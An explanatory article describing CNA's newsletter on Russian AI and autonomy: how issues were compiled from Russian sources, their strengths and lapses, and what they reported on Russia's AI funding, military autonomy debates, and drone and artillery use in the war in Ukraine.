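# CNA's "AI and Autonomy in Russia" newsletter

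## What the newsletter is and how an issue was made

*AI and Autonomy in Russia* is an English-language newsletter in which analysts at CNA, a US nonprofit research organisation, summarised Russian reporting on artificial intelligence and autonomy. Autonomy here means a machine's ability to do all or part of a task without a person directing each step. The newsletter covered both civilian and military work, and its known issues run from 2020 to September 2022. It drew on open-source material, meaning information anyone may lawfully obtain, such as press reports, official documents and company announcements.

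CNA operates the Center for Naval Analyses. The Naval Postgraduate School's notice about CNA's work, *AI and Autonomy in Russia*, describes the center as a federally funded research and development centre sponsored by the US Navy. CNA's Russia Studies Program produced the newsletter. The newsletter's first sponsor was the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the Pentagon's main office for bringing AI into the US armed forces.

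The published reasons for the project are in CNA's words, not JAIC's. According to its abstract, CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia, Issue 5* (2020) was meant to provide timely information on civilian and military AI in Russia, especially on how the country was applying AI to its forces. On its project page, *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, CNA argued that Russia might not be a main source of AI innovation but was investing in the field and trying to profit from it, and that US policymakers needed to take this into account. It added that new initiatives were appearing almost daily, which is a reason to publish a regular digest and not just a single study. Russia had unveiled a national AI strategy in October 2019, and for much of 2020 its ministries were still revising the programmes meant to carry it out. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia, Issue 11* (2020) refers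 readers to four earlier issues for the history of one federal project.

### The run of issues

The oldest issue in CNA's online archive is Issue 5, dated 1 July 2020. Issue 11 came out 86 days later, a pace of about one issue every two weeks. No date was found for Issue 1, but counting back at that pace puts it in early May 2020.

The series began as *Artificial Intelligence in Russia*. It still had that name in CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia, Issue 20* (2021), dated 16 February, but had changed it by CNA's *AI and Autonomy in Russia, Issue 23* (2021), dated 8 October. CNA fell behind its fortnightly schedule for a while, taking nearly eight months to get from Issue 20 to Issue 23. Midway through that period, the same programme published a book-length study that built on the first year of newsletters, Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*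 (2021) (the 2021 report, from here on). Finishing it may well explain the slowdown. The newsletter's new name matches the report's title.

After Issue 23 the pace recovered to about one issue every fifteen days. The analysts wrote in CNA's *AI and Autonomy in Russia* (2022), a short retrospective on their findings, that they had kept producing the newsletter after the report came out. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia, Issue 45* (2022) appeared on 7 September 2022. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia, Special Issue* (2022) followed a day later. Instead of the usual format, it consists of translations of three articles from Russian military journals, all written after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

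No later issue is known. In September 2025, CNA's web page for the newsletter still led with the special issue and described the series as biweekly. No statement from CNA that it cancelled the series has been found.

### Who wrote it

The newsletter was produced by a team in CNA's Russia Studies Program, although people often credit it to one analyst, Samuel Bendett. The cover of Issue 5 credits the program as a whole. The issue also contains the cataloguing form that US government-funded reports carry, with "The Russia Studies Program (Anya Fink)" in the author field. Fink's name is on the form for Issue 11 too. The 2021 report has eight authors: Jeffrey Edmonds, Bendett, Fink, Mary Chesnut, Dmitry Gorenburg, Michael Kofman, Kasey Stricklin and Julian Waller. They describe the newsletter as something "the team developed and implemented".

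Bendett was the most visible member of that team. In *Russian Advances in Military Automation and AI* (2020), the transcript of an event at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the host introduces him as an adviser at CNA and an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS. His research at CNAS covers Russian uncrewed systems and military AI, along with naval capabilities and decision-making in crises. The attribution is understandable, since six of the ten staff articles and appearances listed on an older version of CNA's project page are his. One is a 2020 episode of the podcast *AI with AI*, on which he discussed Russian AI and the Russia programme's continuing series.

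### From Russian press to English item

The analysts began each issue by reading source material. For Issue 5 they used the news agencies TASS and Interfax, national newspapers such as *Izvestiya* and *Kommersant*, trade sites including CNews and D-Russia.ru, and material straight from ministries, universities and companies. Stories ranged from those based on a single press release about a training course to those that combined several reports on one theme.

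The analysts then sorted the stories into regular sections. In 2020 these were governance and law, military and security, companies and markets, and education and training, followed by a "spotlight" on one organisation or machine. Issue 5 spotlighted the Advanced Research Foundation, a Russian state body that CNA compared to DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, and Issue 11 spotlighted Marker, an uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV). Foreign ties had no section at first, so a meeting between Russian and Japanese officials went under governance, and a Huawei course at a college in Yekaterinburg went under education. By Issue 45 the newsletter had added a section on international collaboration and renamed the education section "human capital".

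Each item opened with an English summary of one paragraph to a few pages, usually with phrases such as "according to reports" to show that the claims were not the analysts' own. The sources followed, typically with the Russian headline, an English translation, the outlet, the date and a web address, so that readers who knew Russian could check the originals.

In the early issues, items ended with a paragraph labeled "CNA Commentary", as all fourteen numbered items in Issue 5 do. The analysts could add background or doubt there, and the quality varied a good deal. In the commentary on an electronic voting project, they noted that the US government had barred its own agencies from using products of the developer, Kaspersky Lab, over suspected ties to Russian intelligence. The commentary on the Japanese meeting is a single sentence saying that Russia wanted more varied partners. Two education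 items, on a student hackathon and a programming school, have nearly identical commentary.

The method is more useful in item 5 of that issue, which combines two stories from 17 June 2020. The first, from the website Voennoe.rf, was about a system that the state corporation Rostec and the industrial software firm Zyfra were developing for manufacturing engines for the Yak-130, a military jet trainer. Engineers would enter data on an engine's components and assembly conditions. The software would then build a mathematical model of the finished engine, a "digital twin", and predict whether the real engine would pass its tests. The promised gains were fewer physical tests, better engines and faster production.

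The second story, from *Izvestiya*, was about a plan to let Ka-52M helicopter crews control drones. Russian military experts imagined one network linking the helicopters and drones with airborne troops and ground-based air defences. All targeting data would go to an automated command system, whose AI elements would help assign forces to each task.

CNA's summary opened by reporting that Russian companies had used AI both in military manufacturing and as a decision-making tool in the national command system. The commentary explains that in both cases, software gathers scattered data in one place and takes over work that people did by hand. It describes the command systems as tools that sift intelligence, from intercepted signals to reports by human sources, for a human operator who decides. It adds that such systems were still in research, development and testing, some of them since 2018,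 though it cites no source for that date. This places them roughly between the proposal in the *Izvestiya* story and the working capability that the summary's first sentence suggests. The commentary does not say whether the engine model predicted anything correctly.

Issue 6, published by CNA (2020) later in July, still had a separate commentary paragraph. In Issue 11, at the end of September, the governance items have none, and the analysts' remarks appear in the running text. For example, when a government document listed "strong AI", meaning AI equal to human intelligence, among its research priorities, the analysts called this overly ambitious and suspected that the drafters meant something more modest.

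The newsletter had also changed by 2022. Issue 45 opens with a page of highlights, and most items begin with a sentence in bold that gives the news. Counting spotlights, it has 34 items, compared with 15 in Issue 5. Nearly all its news was at least a month old, whereas the latest story in Issue 5 had appeared about a week before the cover date.

### How much of it was military

Given the sponsor, a reader might expect a newsletter mostly about weapons. A count of the items shows otherwise.

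| Section | Issue 5, July 2020 | Issue 45, September 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and law | 4 | 2 |
| Military and security | 2 | 4 |
| Companies and markets | 4 | 14 |
| Education and human capital | 4 | 4 |
| International collaboration | no such section | 9 |
| Spotlight | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 34 |

The military section supplied about one item in eight in both issues, even though Issue 45 appeared six months into the full-scale war in Ukraine. This somewhat understates the military content, though military items are a small minority by any fair count. Both spotlights relate to defence (the one in Issue 45 is about volunteers who wanted to train drone operators), as do some items in other sections, such as the one on US sanctions against a Moscow institute for its part in military drone projects. However, one of the two items in Issue 5's military section is about a satellite for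 tracking space debris.

The balance follows from CNA's purpose. Edmonds and colleagues write that the newsletters helped them map the relationships between organisations in the public, private and military sectors, and identify where to look further. The Yak-130 story is a small example, since Zyfra sold software to industry in general. A digest covering only the defence ministry would have been a poor guide to where its technology came from. Two issues are a small sample, though, and the shares may have differed in others.

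### What the method could not catch

The newsletter relied on what Russians chose to publish, which limited its quality. Ministries announce plans more readily than failures, and firms describe their products to appeal to customers. The analysts were aware of this, and remarked in Issue 45 that official reporting was "cheerful" about the spread of AI. But the same issue repeats sales copy in an item on a data storage product by the firm Argo, crediting the software with "unsurpassed scalability" without attributing the claim to the company.

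Mixing the commentary into the items made such lapses harder to spot. Another item in Issue 45, on a proposed tax on Russians working remotely from abroad, mentions a minister's claim that 80 per cent of mobile phone users who left Russia in late February had returned. It then adds that the tax plan suggests the figure is too high. The point is sensible, but the item rests on one article from The Bell, an independent Russian outlet, and readers can't tell from the wording whether the judgment is The Bell's or CNA's, which the 2020 format would have made clear.

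Translation was also a weak point. The analysts rendered Vepr ("wild boar"), the name of a planned system for finding false information online, as "Vapor". In a passage about companies struggling to get grants, an executive asks for faster work from "grenade structures", presumably meaning the bodies that award them. Neither error changes the story, but they suggest that some text went out without a careful check against the original, which matters in a digest for people who cannot read Russian.

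Edmonds and colleagues acknowledged that many of the people who speak and write about AI in Russia do not necessarily understand the field, and that they had to weigh this against the wish to collect as much as possible. For the 2021 report, they took advice from CNA's Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence on the technical significance of their sources. They also warned that the report was not mainly a technical review. That warning applies even more to a fortnightly digest. When a newspaper called a system "AI-enabled", the analysts could compare the claim with earlier reports or ask a colleague if it was plausible, but they could not test it because they had no access to the software. The label might cover a trained neural network or fairly ordinary automation, and a newsletter item would often look the same in either case.

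## What it reported about Russia's AI plans and military debate

In the 2021 report, which summed up the newsletter's findings up to then, Edmonds and colleagues expected no Russian breakthroughs in AI. They expected Russia to follow close behind the leading countries and make good use of what others invented, especially in weapons. They borrowed a comparison from Gregory Allen, then head of strategy and communications at the JAIC. Russia did little of the basic research that produced the internet but became a leader in using it as a weapon, and it might do the same with AI.

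The comparison is weaker than it looks because an online influence campaign needs skilled people and little equipment, whereas drones and command systems have to be mass-produced. Edmonds and colleagues themselves judged Russia good at research and prototypes but poor at serial production, typically because one supplier fails to deliver an essential component. They estimated that the defence ministry carried over perhaps 5 per cent of its budget every year because industry could not keep up.

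### State plans and state money

The government gave the job of planning Russian AI to Sber, the state-owned bank formerly called Sberbank. Sber drafted the AI roadmap and the national strategy of October 2019, then the "federal project" of August 2020, which added funding and targets to the strategy. Yandex, the country's largest technology company, had a much smaller role. According to Edmonds and colleagues, officials distrusted it because it was private, and in 2019 a restructuring gave a Kremlin-linked group a veto over its major decisions.

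The planned sums, in billions of roubles, moved around a good deal:

| Date | Plan | Total | From the state budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Sber's roadmap, to 2024 | 392 | 57 |
| Before August 2020 | Federal project, original proposal | 128.4 | not given |
| August 2020 | Federal project, as approved | about 36 | 22.5 |
| September 2020 | Federal project, in the draft budget | not given | 16.5 |
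| December 2020 | Federal project, as described to President Putin | 86.5 | 24.6 |

In the December version of the plan, Sber, the bank that wrote it, was to pay for most of it by supplying 55 billion roubles. Ministries also did not spend all the money they received. The wider "Digital Economy" programme, which included the AI project, had used only 53.6 per cent of its 2019 budget by the end of that year and 20.6 per cent of its 2020 budget in the first nine months of 2020.

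Issue 7 of the newsletter, from the summer of 2020, reported on the technology industry's criticism of the government. Edmonds and colleagues cite it as a source for a common worry among small and medium-sized firms that state direction would favour state-owned and large companies. Russian survey figures are consistent with this worry, with 72 per cent of large companies using some form of state support, compared with 42 per cent of small ones.

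### People and companies

Estimates of the shortage of skilled people varied widely. A senior official put the gap at 500,000 to a million IT workers. German Gref, Sber's chief executive, said in 2019 that only about 6,000 to 6,500 people in Russia were developing AI, while the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT) counted 16,000 active AI researchers that year. Edmonds and colleagues warn that such figures measure different things. The shortage arose partly because Russian developers earned about a quarter of what Americans did, and many left. In the defence industry, only 4 per cent of specialists were under 30 in 2016.

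The hackathons and programming courses that the newsletter often covered, as in Issue 5 of July 2020, matter mainly as part of a larger national effort. One national contest, "Digital Breakthrough", drew 94,333 registrations that year, and the federal project called for universities to train 4,241 AI specialists a year by 2024, up from 650. The analysts took this effort as proof of the state's priorities but left open whether it would work. They were writing before the emigration that followed the invasion of Ukraine.

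CNA reported that private firms concentrated on language processing and data analysis, with a fast-growing interest in recognising faces and objects. MIPT's online map of 420 Russian AI companies suggests a slightly different order. In February 2021 it showed 63 companies in computer vision, 63 in business analytics and 48 in language processing. Both descriptions may be right, since the map counts companies, not sales.

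The state was an important customer as well as a funder. Issue 9, from about August 2020, covered the "Safe City" programmes, which created a market for video surveillance products. Edmonds and colleagues add that Moscow had over 100,000 cameras by then, and that the start-up NTechLab had first supplied the city with face recognition for police investigations and later adapted it to enforce quarantine. Issue 15 covered farming, another promising market, where Cognitive Pilot, a joint venture between Sber and Cognitive Technologies, was selling self-driving systems. But private investment in AI was only about 172.5 million dollars in 2019.

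### Information dominance

The Russian military wanted AI above all for handling information. Edmonds and colleagues trace this to a longstanding weakness in reconnaissance and a longstanding fear of US precision strikes. Soviet forces had great firepower but struggled to see the battlefield, and Russian reconnaissance performed poorly again in the 2008 war with Georgia. Russian officers had also watched the United States open war after war with salvos of long-range precision weapons, and they expected it to do the same to Russia.

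Their answer was "information dominance", which has a defensive and an offensive part. An army has to collect, analyse and pass on information faster than its opponent, and disrupt the opponent's command system so badly that commanders cannot keep up with events.

The main tool for the defensive half was the automated control system, a family of networks that gather data from many sensors and present it to commanders. In a 2019 drill in the Caspian, air, land and naval forces shared one pool of data. Sensors added targets as they detected them, software with unspecified "AI elements" analysed the data, and the command chose a method of attack for each type of target. In June 2019 a similar network in Crimea linked S-400 and Pantsir air defence systems with aircraft and the Black Sea forces against a simulated attack by 70 cruise missiles. Russian officers call the artillery version a reconnaissance-fire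 contour. It links sensors such as drones to guns to shorten the time from detection to strike. People still operated these systems, but the defence ministry expected later versions to find targets and allot missiles without human operators.

In December 2019 the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, described a database of past wars at the National Defence Management Centre in Moscow that would work as an "alarm clock". If planners entered the ships, aircraft and missiles used in the campaign against Yugoslavia, the system would warn them when a similar force gathered elsewhere and recommend a response. Edmonds and colleagues compared it to a DARPA research project with similar aims. Earlier systems in the field had failed to match patterns to real events or had needed too much manual training, and the researchers found almost no information on how the Russian system coded past conflicts or learned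 from mistakes.

The newsletter profiled Bylina, an offensive electronic warfare system that fills five trucks. According to Russian press reports, it surveys the radio spectrum, sorts friendly from hostile transmitters without an operator's help, and then jams the hostile ones. It passed its formal tests in 2017, and the Defense Ministry planned to give it to every electronic warfare brigade by 2025.

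### Autonomy in vehicles and weapons

Russian officers wanted autonomous machines mainly to keep soldiers out of danger, and some also mentioned the country's shrinking population. By July 2018 Russian drones had flown more than 23,000 missions in Syria, but Russia had no true strike drone there and left the attacks to artillery and crewed aircraft. Russia planned to fill this gap with Okhotnik, a 20-tonne stealth drone that first flew alongside the Su-57 fighter in September 2019. Officials promised deliveries from 2024.

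It was often hard to tell how autonomous a given machine was. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy separates weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves from weapons that only engage targets a person has selected. Edmonds and colleagues found no equally clear distinction in Russian usage. The defence ministry's encyclopedia defines a robotic system as one that acts "both autonomously and with an operator in the control loop", a definition broad enough to cover nearly any level of autonomy.

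The newsletter also profiled the POM-3 landmine, whose developer said that it could tell a soldier from a farmer. A seismic sensor in the ground picks up footsteps, and an algorithm compares the vibrations with stored patterns. If they match a soldier's, the mine throws its warhead a metre or more into the air, where it explodes. CNA's analysts pointed out that sea mines had long recognised ships by similar signatures, so it was unclear what AI added. They also found it unclear what the mine had to assume about how farmers walk.

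CNA's catalogue of military systems included anything that the Russian press linked to AI or autonomy, so the same table lists both the engine-testing software from Issue 5 and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead. The table is useful as a list of Russian claims, but it is a poor measure of what the systems can do.

### The institutions and the Marker project

The Advanced Research Foundation built experimental machines for the armed forces. ERA, the defence ministry's "technopolis" for military innovation, was meant to bring civilian and military researchers together. The ministry and the Kurchatov Institute, a state research centre, were starting a scientific journal under ERA's name. Edmonds and colleagues thought links between civilian and military researchers had been few but were growing, and could not tell whether private companies were taking part.

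Russia's defence ministry said in April 2021 that it would set up a department for AI, and announced its official creation sixteen months later. In its retrospective, CNA (2022) reported that the ministry wanted to consolidate research scattered across its own departments, institutes and defence companies. The analysts expected existing projects to report to the new department.

In 2020 the ministry ordered an AI system for 387.8 million roubles (roughly 5 million dollars) under a published contract, according to an article by the military lawyer Colonel E. A. Glukhov that CNA translated in September 2022. The article also lists the ministry's planned spending on AI research for 2020, 2021 and 2022, which adds up to almost exactly the price of that contract, so the two may well be the same money. For comparison, the article gives Pentagon spending on AI as 2.5 billion dollars in the 2021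 fiscal year, though the Russian figures would not include secret contracts.

The analysts wrote spotlights in 2020 on the Advanced Research Foundation and its Marker ground vehicle, and returned to Marker in the 2021 report. The foundation was developing it with the company Android Technology as a "soldier's assistant". There were two tracked and two wheeled versions, and a fifth was to follow that would use the results. A soldier could point a rifle at a target and Marker would take over the target. It could carry a machine gun, anti-tank missiles and grenade launchers, and was to launch small drones for reconnaissance or attack. Oleg Martyanov, who ran the foundation's robotics centre, described a future in which five Markers would work on a task together and share information.

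Edmonds and colleagues described Marker as a test bed, useful for trying out neural networks and bringing companies into contact with the ministry. They concluded that Russia could not yet build the fully autonomous vehicles the foundation had in mind. But they relied largely on the foundation's own website, a promotional video and an interview with Martyanov, none of which could show how Marker performed outside its developers' presentations.

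### Who decides to fire

Russian writers disagreed about how much control people should keep over AI. One camp wanted to keep an operator in the decision cycle. Putin said in 2020 that AI would never replace people and that machines should be "faithful assistants". V. M. Burenok and two co-authors had argued in 2018 that AI lacked the training data to produce the inventive, risky solutions that a good commander finds. They also worried about machines that set their own goals. The NATO Defense College describes Burenok as a long-standing leader of Russian military debates who had earlier directed research on using precision strikes to manage escalation.

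The other camp thought full autonomy was inevitable. Colonel-General Vladimir Zarudnitsky, head of the General Staff's academy, wrote in 2021 that Russia had to plan for a shift from controlling robots to "setting tasks" for them. Three colonels, D. V. Galkin, P. A. Polyandra and A. V. Stepanov, discussed a network that would connect all of an army's AI systems and let them work out their own sequences of steps from detection to strike. Writers in this camp usually concluded that machines would replace people at the tactical level.

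Edmonds and colleagues concluded that nobody had said where human control should end and independent action begin. The camps overlap, though. Vitaly Davydov, deputy director of the Advanced Research Foundation, said that robots would gradually replace soldiers but that a person would set the task and keep control, which is close to Zarudnitsky's formula. The camps have not settled whether a person must approve each strike. The answer may also depend on the weapon, since the same three colonels wanted people to make the final decision on nuclear use. Perimeter, the Soviet-built nuclear retaliation system nicknamed the "Dead Hand", has sensors that can detect an attack, but analysts believe that a human crew still has to confirm the launch.

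The sense of inevitability came partly from Russian beliefs about what the United States and China intended. The colonels cited an American essay by Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin that called for a US "dead hand". They did not mention that Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then director of the JAIC, had publicly rejected the idea in September 2019.

### Three articles from *Military Thought*

The September 2022 special issue gave English-speaking readers direct access to this debate through three articles published that summer in *Military Thought*, the journal of the Russian General Staff.

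Lieutenant General A. V. Sergeantov and two co-authors wrote that future wars would start with an artificial crisis, pass through a short active phase and end in a long settlement. Attackers would strike from a distance, targeting the political leadership first and the armed forces last. Continuous front lines would disappear and mass armies would lose their purpose. They wrote only a few sentences about AI, saying that commanders would use it to keep up with the pace.

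The article also reported that military experts considered large-scale war "unlikely" before 2030. It appeared in the journal's sixth issue of 2022, months after Russia invaded Ukraine. It does not define large-scale war, but it lists regional and local wars separately, so the term may have meant a war between great powers. The article may also have been out of date when it appeared. CNA introduced all three articles as written after the invasion, but this one never mentions Ukraine, and its latest example is the unrest in Kazakhstan in January 2022.

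The article on drones by Lieutenant General G. V. Yeryomin and Colonel S. N. Chorny is far more concrete, and it is blunt about Russian failings. They wrote that existing defences against small drones were "ineffective". Radars missed small, slow, low-flying targets, the fuses of anti-aircraft missiles often failed to trigger, and the missiles cost too much to use on cheap drones. Jammers did not cover all the necessary frequencies. But small drones also had weaknesses, because radio emissions revealed the location of their control stations, and their control and navigation signals were easy to jam.

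The two officers proposed a combined system of detection, attack and protection within the existing air defences. In their "Single Observer" method, any unit that spots a drone reports it to one command post in a common coordinate system. In the "Air Defence-EW Barrier", a mixed unit tries to jam the drone and shoots it down if that fails. Much of this needs little AI. One option for passing on sightings is a tablet with a target grid, and another is for staff to type in the coordinates by hand. The officers also listed the lack of effective control as a common problem and called for air defence command posts to exchange data with those of other branches. The press had credited the automated control systems with doing this in the 2019 exercises.

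Glukhov's article is about law. Unlike ordinary automation, Glukhov argued, AI can go beyond its original program, a distinction taken from Burenok. Russian rules on AI dealt mostly with civil matters such as ownership and compensation. No Russian or international law, in Glukhov's reading, required a person to take part when a robot kills. And because the constitution forbids punishing an act that was not an offence at the time, a gap in the rules could leave nobody liable. Glukhov wanted legislators to:

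- define where the armed forces may use AI, whether it may process personal data and state secrets, and which decisions people must make;
- name the weapons that must never have AI, because only a person may pull the trigger;
- set out the duties of the officials who use it, so that it does not become a tool for war crimes;
- say when AI may act alone, for example against a missile approaching a command centre, and settle the question for offensive and cyber operations;
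- protect operators who reject a machine's advice, so that they are more than "Pavlov's dog" with a weapon;
- give owners and regulators objective information about what a system does;
- require it to stop attacking people who surrender, are wounded or turn out to be non-combatants;
- restrict who may own and use military AI;
- divide liability between the state, the command and the manufacturer, including for cyber attacks, technical faults and systems that have changed themselves through learning.

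This is the special issue's most direct attempt to draw the boundary that CNA's analysts had found missing a year earlier. Glukhov would let a machine defend a headquarters by itself and keep some weapons under human control, but did not say which weapons or who should decide in an attack.

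## What it reported about the war in Ukraine

Three weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, two of the newsletter's analysts published *Russian Military Autonomy in a Ukraine Conflict*, a paper for the JAIC on the uncrewed machines Russia might use there (Edmonds and Bendett, 2022). They expected drones to play a large part and ground and naval robots a small one.

### What the analysts expected

Edmonds and Bendett were confident about drones because Russia had more than 2,000 of them and had used them heavily in Syria, where its forces operated 60 to 70 a day by late 2017. The military had also begun to arm the Orlan-10, its most common reconnaissance drone, and the longer-range Forpost, which would give it the strike drones it had lacked in Syria. They expected drones to help Russian forces attack command posts, air defences and military units.

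Edmonds and Bendett expected less of UGVs because the Uran-9, an armed vehicle that Russia tried out in Syria, had communications and weapons failures, and its operator struggled to see what was around it. The demining robots had done better, though their operators had to stay fairly close. The paper's appendix lists 18 systems that Russia might use in Ukraine: eleven kinds of drone, three naval systems and four demining or firefighting UGVs. Despite the word "autonomy" in the title, they wrote little about which of these machines could act without an operator.

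Issue 32 of the newsletter came out on 21 February 2022, three days before the invasion, and its military section does not mention Ukraine. Much of the section covers machines still being developed or tested. The drone maker Kronstadt planned to fly its long-range Sirius strike drone that May and possibly mass-produce it from 2023. Kronstadt also had contracts for preliminary designs of Grom, a drone that would fly ahead of crewed aircraft, and Molniya, a small drone for swarms. The defence ministry had just tested two unmanned ground vehicles near Moscow, one of which carried supplies and allegedly used AI to navigate. In April, a Russian military journal praised Grom and Molniya, and the analysts wrote in Issue 36 that the article seemed "a bit disconnected" from the fighting.

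The forecast about drones looked doubtful at first. Issue 34, from 21 March, reported that Russian drones had seemed scarce at the start of the invasion but were appearing in growing numbers. The evidence included a defence ministry video of an Orion drone striking what the ministry called a Ukrainian command post, though the issue warned that nobody had verified it.

### The reconnaissance-fire contour

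The drones mainly found targets for artillery. The newsletter followed the reconnaissance-fire contour, which Russian forces had practised for years, more closely than any other military subject. Issues 43 and 45 described it, mainly from Russian military accounts.

An Orlan-10 crew finds a Ukrainian position or vehicle and sends its coordinates to the artillery. In one account, the data go to a field headquarters as well as to the battery commanders. The battery then fires howitzers, mortars or rockets, and the drone crew can watch where the rounds land and correct the aim. The gunners usually move afterwards so that Ukrainian forces cannot find them and fire back.

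The best-known figure is the defence ministry's claim that Uragan rocket launchers struck targets no more than five minutes after an Orlan-10 drone sent the coordinates. It comes from a video of the launchers firing that the ministry released in early July 2022, and it excludes the time the drone spent searching. *Red Star*, a defence ministry newspaper, claimed more broadly that a howitzer unit took only minutes from detection to strike. Neither claim is backed by independent timing, and the analysts pointed out that the ministry published such videos to maintain support for the war.

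A drone operator's account in a Russian newspaper, cited in Issue 37, suggests that a whole hunt could take much longer. The operator's Orlan-10 found a Ukrainian artillery battery, and Russian guns destroyed one target. The rest of the battery moved off, and the drone followed it for several hours before the operator passed on new coordinates for a final strike. The analysts wrote that this strike "supposedly" destroyed what was left.

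CNA was slow to conclude that the contour worked. In March it could not tell whether Russia was using the contour in Ukraine at all, because Ukrainian forces had shot down or captured so many drones. In April it saw more drones helping with targeting but did not know how well the parts of the contour worked together, or how the practice compared with the theory in Russian military writing. By May it was calling the Orlan-10 a "potent weapon" as long as the drone could guide fire, even though Russia was losing many of them. By August it described drone targeting as standard practice on both sides.

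In these accounts, people watch the video, choose the target and decide to fire. The speed comes from good communications and practice, and none of it requires AI. Russian units were still rehearsing the method before deployment. In a July exercise in the Chechen mountains, artillery carried out about 70 strikes using coordinates from a drone and from Strelets, a portable system for sharing targeting data.

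### Small drones and the people who fly them

Edmonds and Bendett had reported that the Russian defence ministry promised in January 2021 to buy small quadcopters for all its services. A year and a half later, Russian soldiers, like Ukrainian ones, were flying large numbers of Chinese quadcopters made by DJI, especially the Mavic, a civilian model. The soldiers used them to watch the enemy, direct artillery and drop munitions. Sales were officially banned in both countries, but the drones kept reaching the front, partly through volunteers.

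Russian industry was trying to catch up. In August 2022 the arms company Almaz-Antey announced a light drone with a range of up to 5 kilometres, which could follow a preloaded route without contact with its operator. The company said 90 per cent of the drone's components were Russian. The analysts noted that it did not identify the other 10 per cent, which matters because a drone can depend on a single imported part.

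Russia's defences against small drones had also lagged. After encountering improvised drones in Syria, Russia had developed anti-drone rifles, which jam a drone's control and navigation signals, but the analysts found them "strangely absent" early in the war. In July the ministry showed two types in use, with ranges of 1.5 and 2 kilometres, but the analysts did not know how many had reached Ukraine.

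Jamming gave both sides a reason to make drones less dependent on radio. A drone that flies without a radio link also gives the enemy fewer signals to detect. Issue 42 covers Russia's Zala reconnaissance drones, whose operators could switch between manual and automated control, according to unnamed Russian experts. The item does not explain what the drone could do in automated mode. It may have only followed a set route.

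Both armies also targeted drone operators. The analysts wrote that TASS "noted" the killing of 37 Ukrainian drone operators in two days. They added together two TASS reports, which said Russia's National Guard had killed 13 and then 24 operators in the Luhansk region. "Claimed" would have been a safer verb, since the analysts gave no other evidence.

The same danger led Russian volunteers to organise Dronnitsa, the subject of the spotlight in Issue 45. The Coordinating Center for Assistance to Novorossiya, a pro-Russian group, planned the event with Telegram channels including one called Game of Drones. It was to run from 1 to 5 September 2022 at Lake Ilmen, near Veliky Novgorod, and bring together pilots of commercial drones from Russia and the two Russian-backed "republics" in eastern Ukraine. The organisers wrote that Ukrainian forces were so good at finding drone operators that there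 was an acute shortage of trained ones. They planned to train instructors, who could train many more pilots, and to make combat drone instruction a recognised speciality.

The programme had three tracks. In the first, experienced operators and instructors would share what they had learned. In the second, the organisers would select potential instructors. The third would consist of public sessions on supplying, maintaining and flying drones in war. Participants would also discuss drone swarms, computer vision and software for analysing video in real time. The organisers wanted a laboratory to coordinate work on piloting, a centre to produce training videos and online courses, and an archive of drone footage to train both pilots and machine-learning systems.

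CNA called Dronnitsa the first event of its kind for pilots of commercial drones and thought the defence ministry would probably take part. The issue appeared two days after Dronnitsa was due to end but still described it as a future event. CNA's only sources were two of the organisers' Telegram channels, so its account describes what the organisers hoped to do.

Four months earlier, the newsletter had covered a plan that needed such an archive. An unnamed military source told the news agency RIA Novosti that Russia might give its drones a digital catalogue of NATO equipment, with visible-light and infrared images. Neural networks would recognise a vehicle even if the drone saw only part of it, and the drone would mark it on a map for commanders. The analysts wrote in Issue 37 that this would take a large set of images, which the army could in theory collect in Ukraine. They did not find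 automatic recognition far-fetched, but doubted that a defence industry under sanctions had the time and money to develop it soon.

### Robots on the ground and drones for tanks

In the newsletter's battlefield reports, UGVs cleared mines, much as Edmonds and Bendett had predicted. Russian engineers used the Uran-6, which an operator steers from up to 800 metres away, to clear large areas in the Donbas and southern Ukraine. In June 2022 the defence ministry released footage of Kobra, a smaller robot that searched for mines and inspected buildings before soldiers went in. No combat UGVs appeared at the front, though the National Guard had drawn up requirements for a production version of Marker to patrol important sites and stop drones.

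Telegram became an important source once the war began, because Russian military experts had moved much of their discussion there. Viktor Murakhovsky, editor of the magazine *Arsenal Otechestva* ("Arsenal of the Fatherland"), used it in June 2022 to discuss how tanks should change. He argued that a tank can destroy any target in its line of sight, but a crew on its own often fails to spot targets and threats in time. He therefore proposed that each tank carry very small drones, as expendable as shells and with a range of 4 to 5 kilometres, to look around corners, over hills and past the edge of a forest.

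Murakhovsky also expected more automation inside tanks, smaller crews and, before long, mixed units in which remotely controlled tanks would go in first. The analysts saw the influence of both sides' heavy tank losses in these predictions. A few weeks after the post, Russian volunteers tried flying a DJI Mavic drone from a tank. Murakhovsky's idea needed little new technology but a large supply of cheap drones, and Russia was getting many of its drones from China.

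### Chips, companies and foreign partners

One item in Issue 32 did foreshadow the effects of the war. Sberbank had rehearsed a sudden loss of foreign technology, including products from Microsoft, Nvidia and Intel. The bank did not publish the results, but experts told *Izvestiya* that hardware would be the bigger problem, because Russia could not make enough of its own.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company and world's largest chip manufacturer, stopped supplying Russia and stopped making the Russian-designed Elbrus and Baikal processors. In March a Russian industry association estimated that the country had enough processors for one to two years, but enough disks and memory for only three or four months. Intel and AMD stopped deliveries, and Oracle, SAP, Cisco and Microsoft suspended sales or operations. By the summer the telecoms company Rostelecom had halted several regional data centres, citing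 the economy and a shortage of imported equipment.

Russian officials turned to import substitution and state money. The government raised support for AI companies under the federal project from 5.26 billion roubles to more than 17 billion. (Issue 37 credits the change to the "State Planning Committee", a defunct Soviet body, but the headline it was translating refers to "state plans".) But more money could not quickly replace a chip factory, and a minister's list of recommended Russian software did not help companies that needed servers.

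China was the obvious alternative, but its companies were wary of American penalties. In April Huawei put its Russian staff on leave for a month and suspended new contracts with mobile operators. Issue 43 then cited a Russian report that Huawei's workforce in the country had grown by 50 per cent in a year, even though it had stopped deliveries to its partners. In August Huawei closed its Russian online shop. The analysts called the company's position ambiguous.

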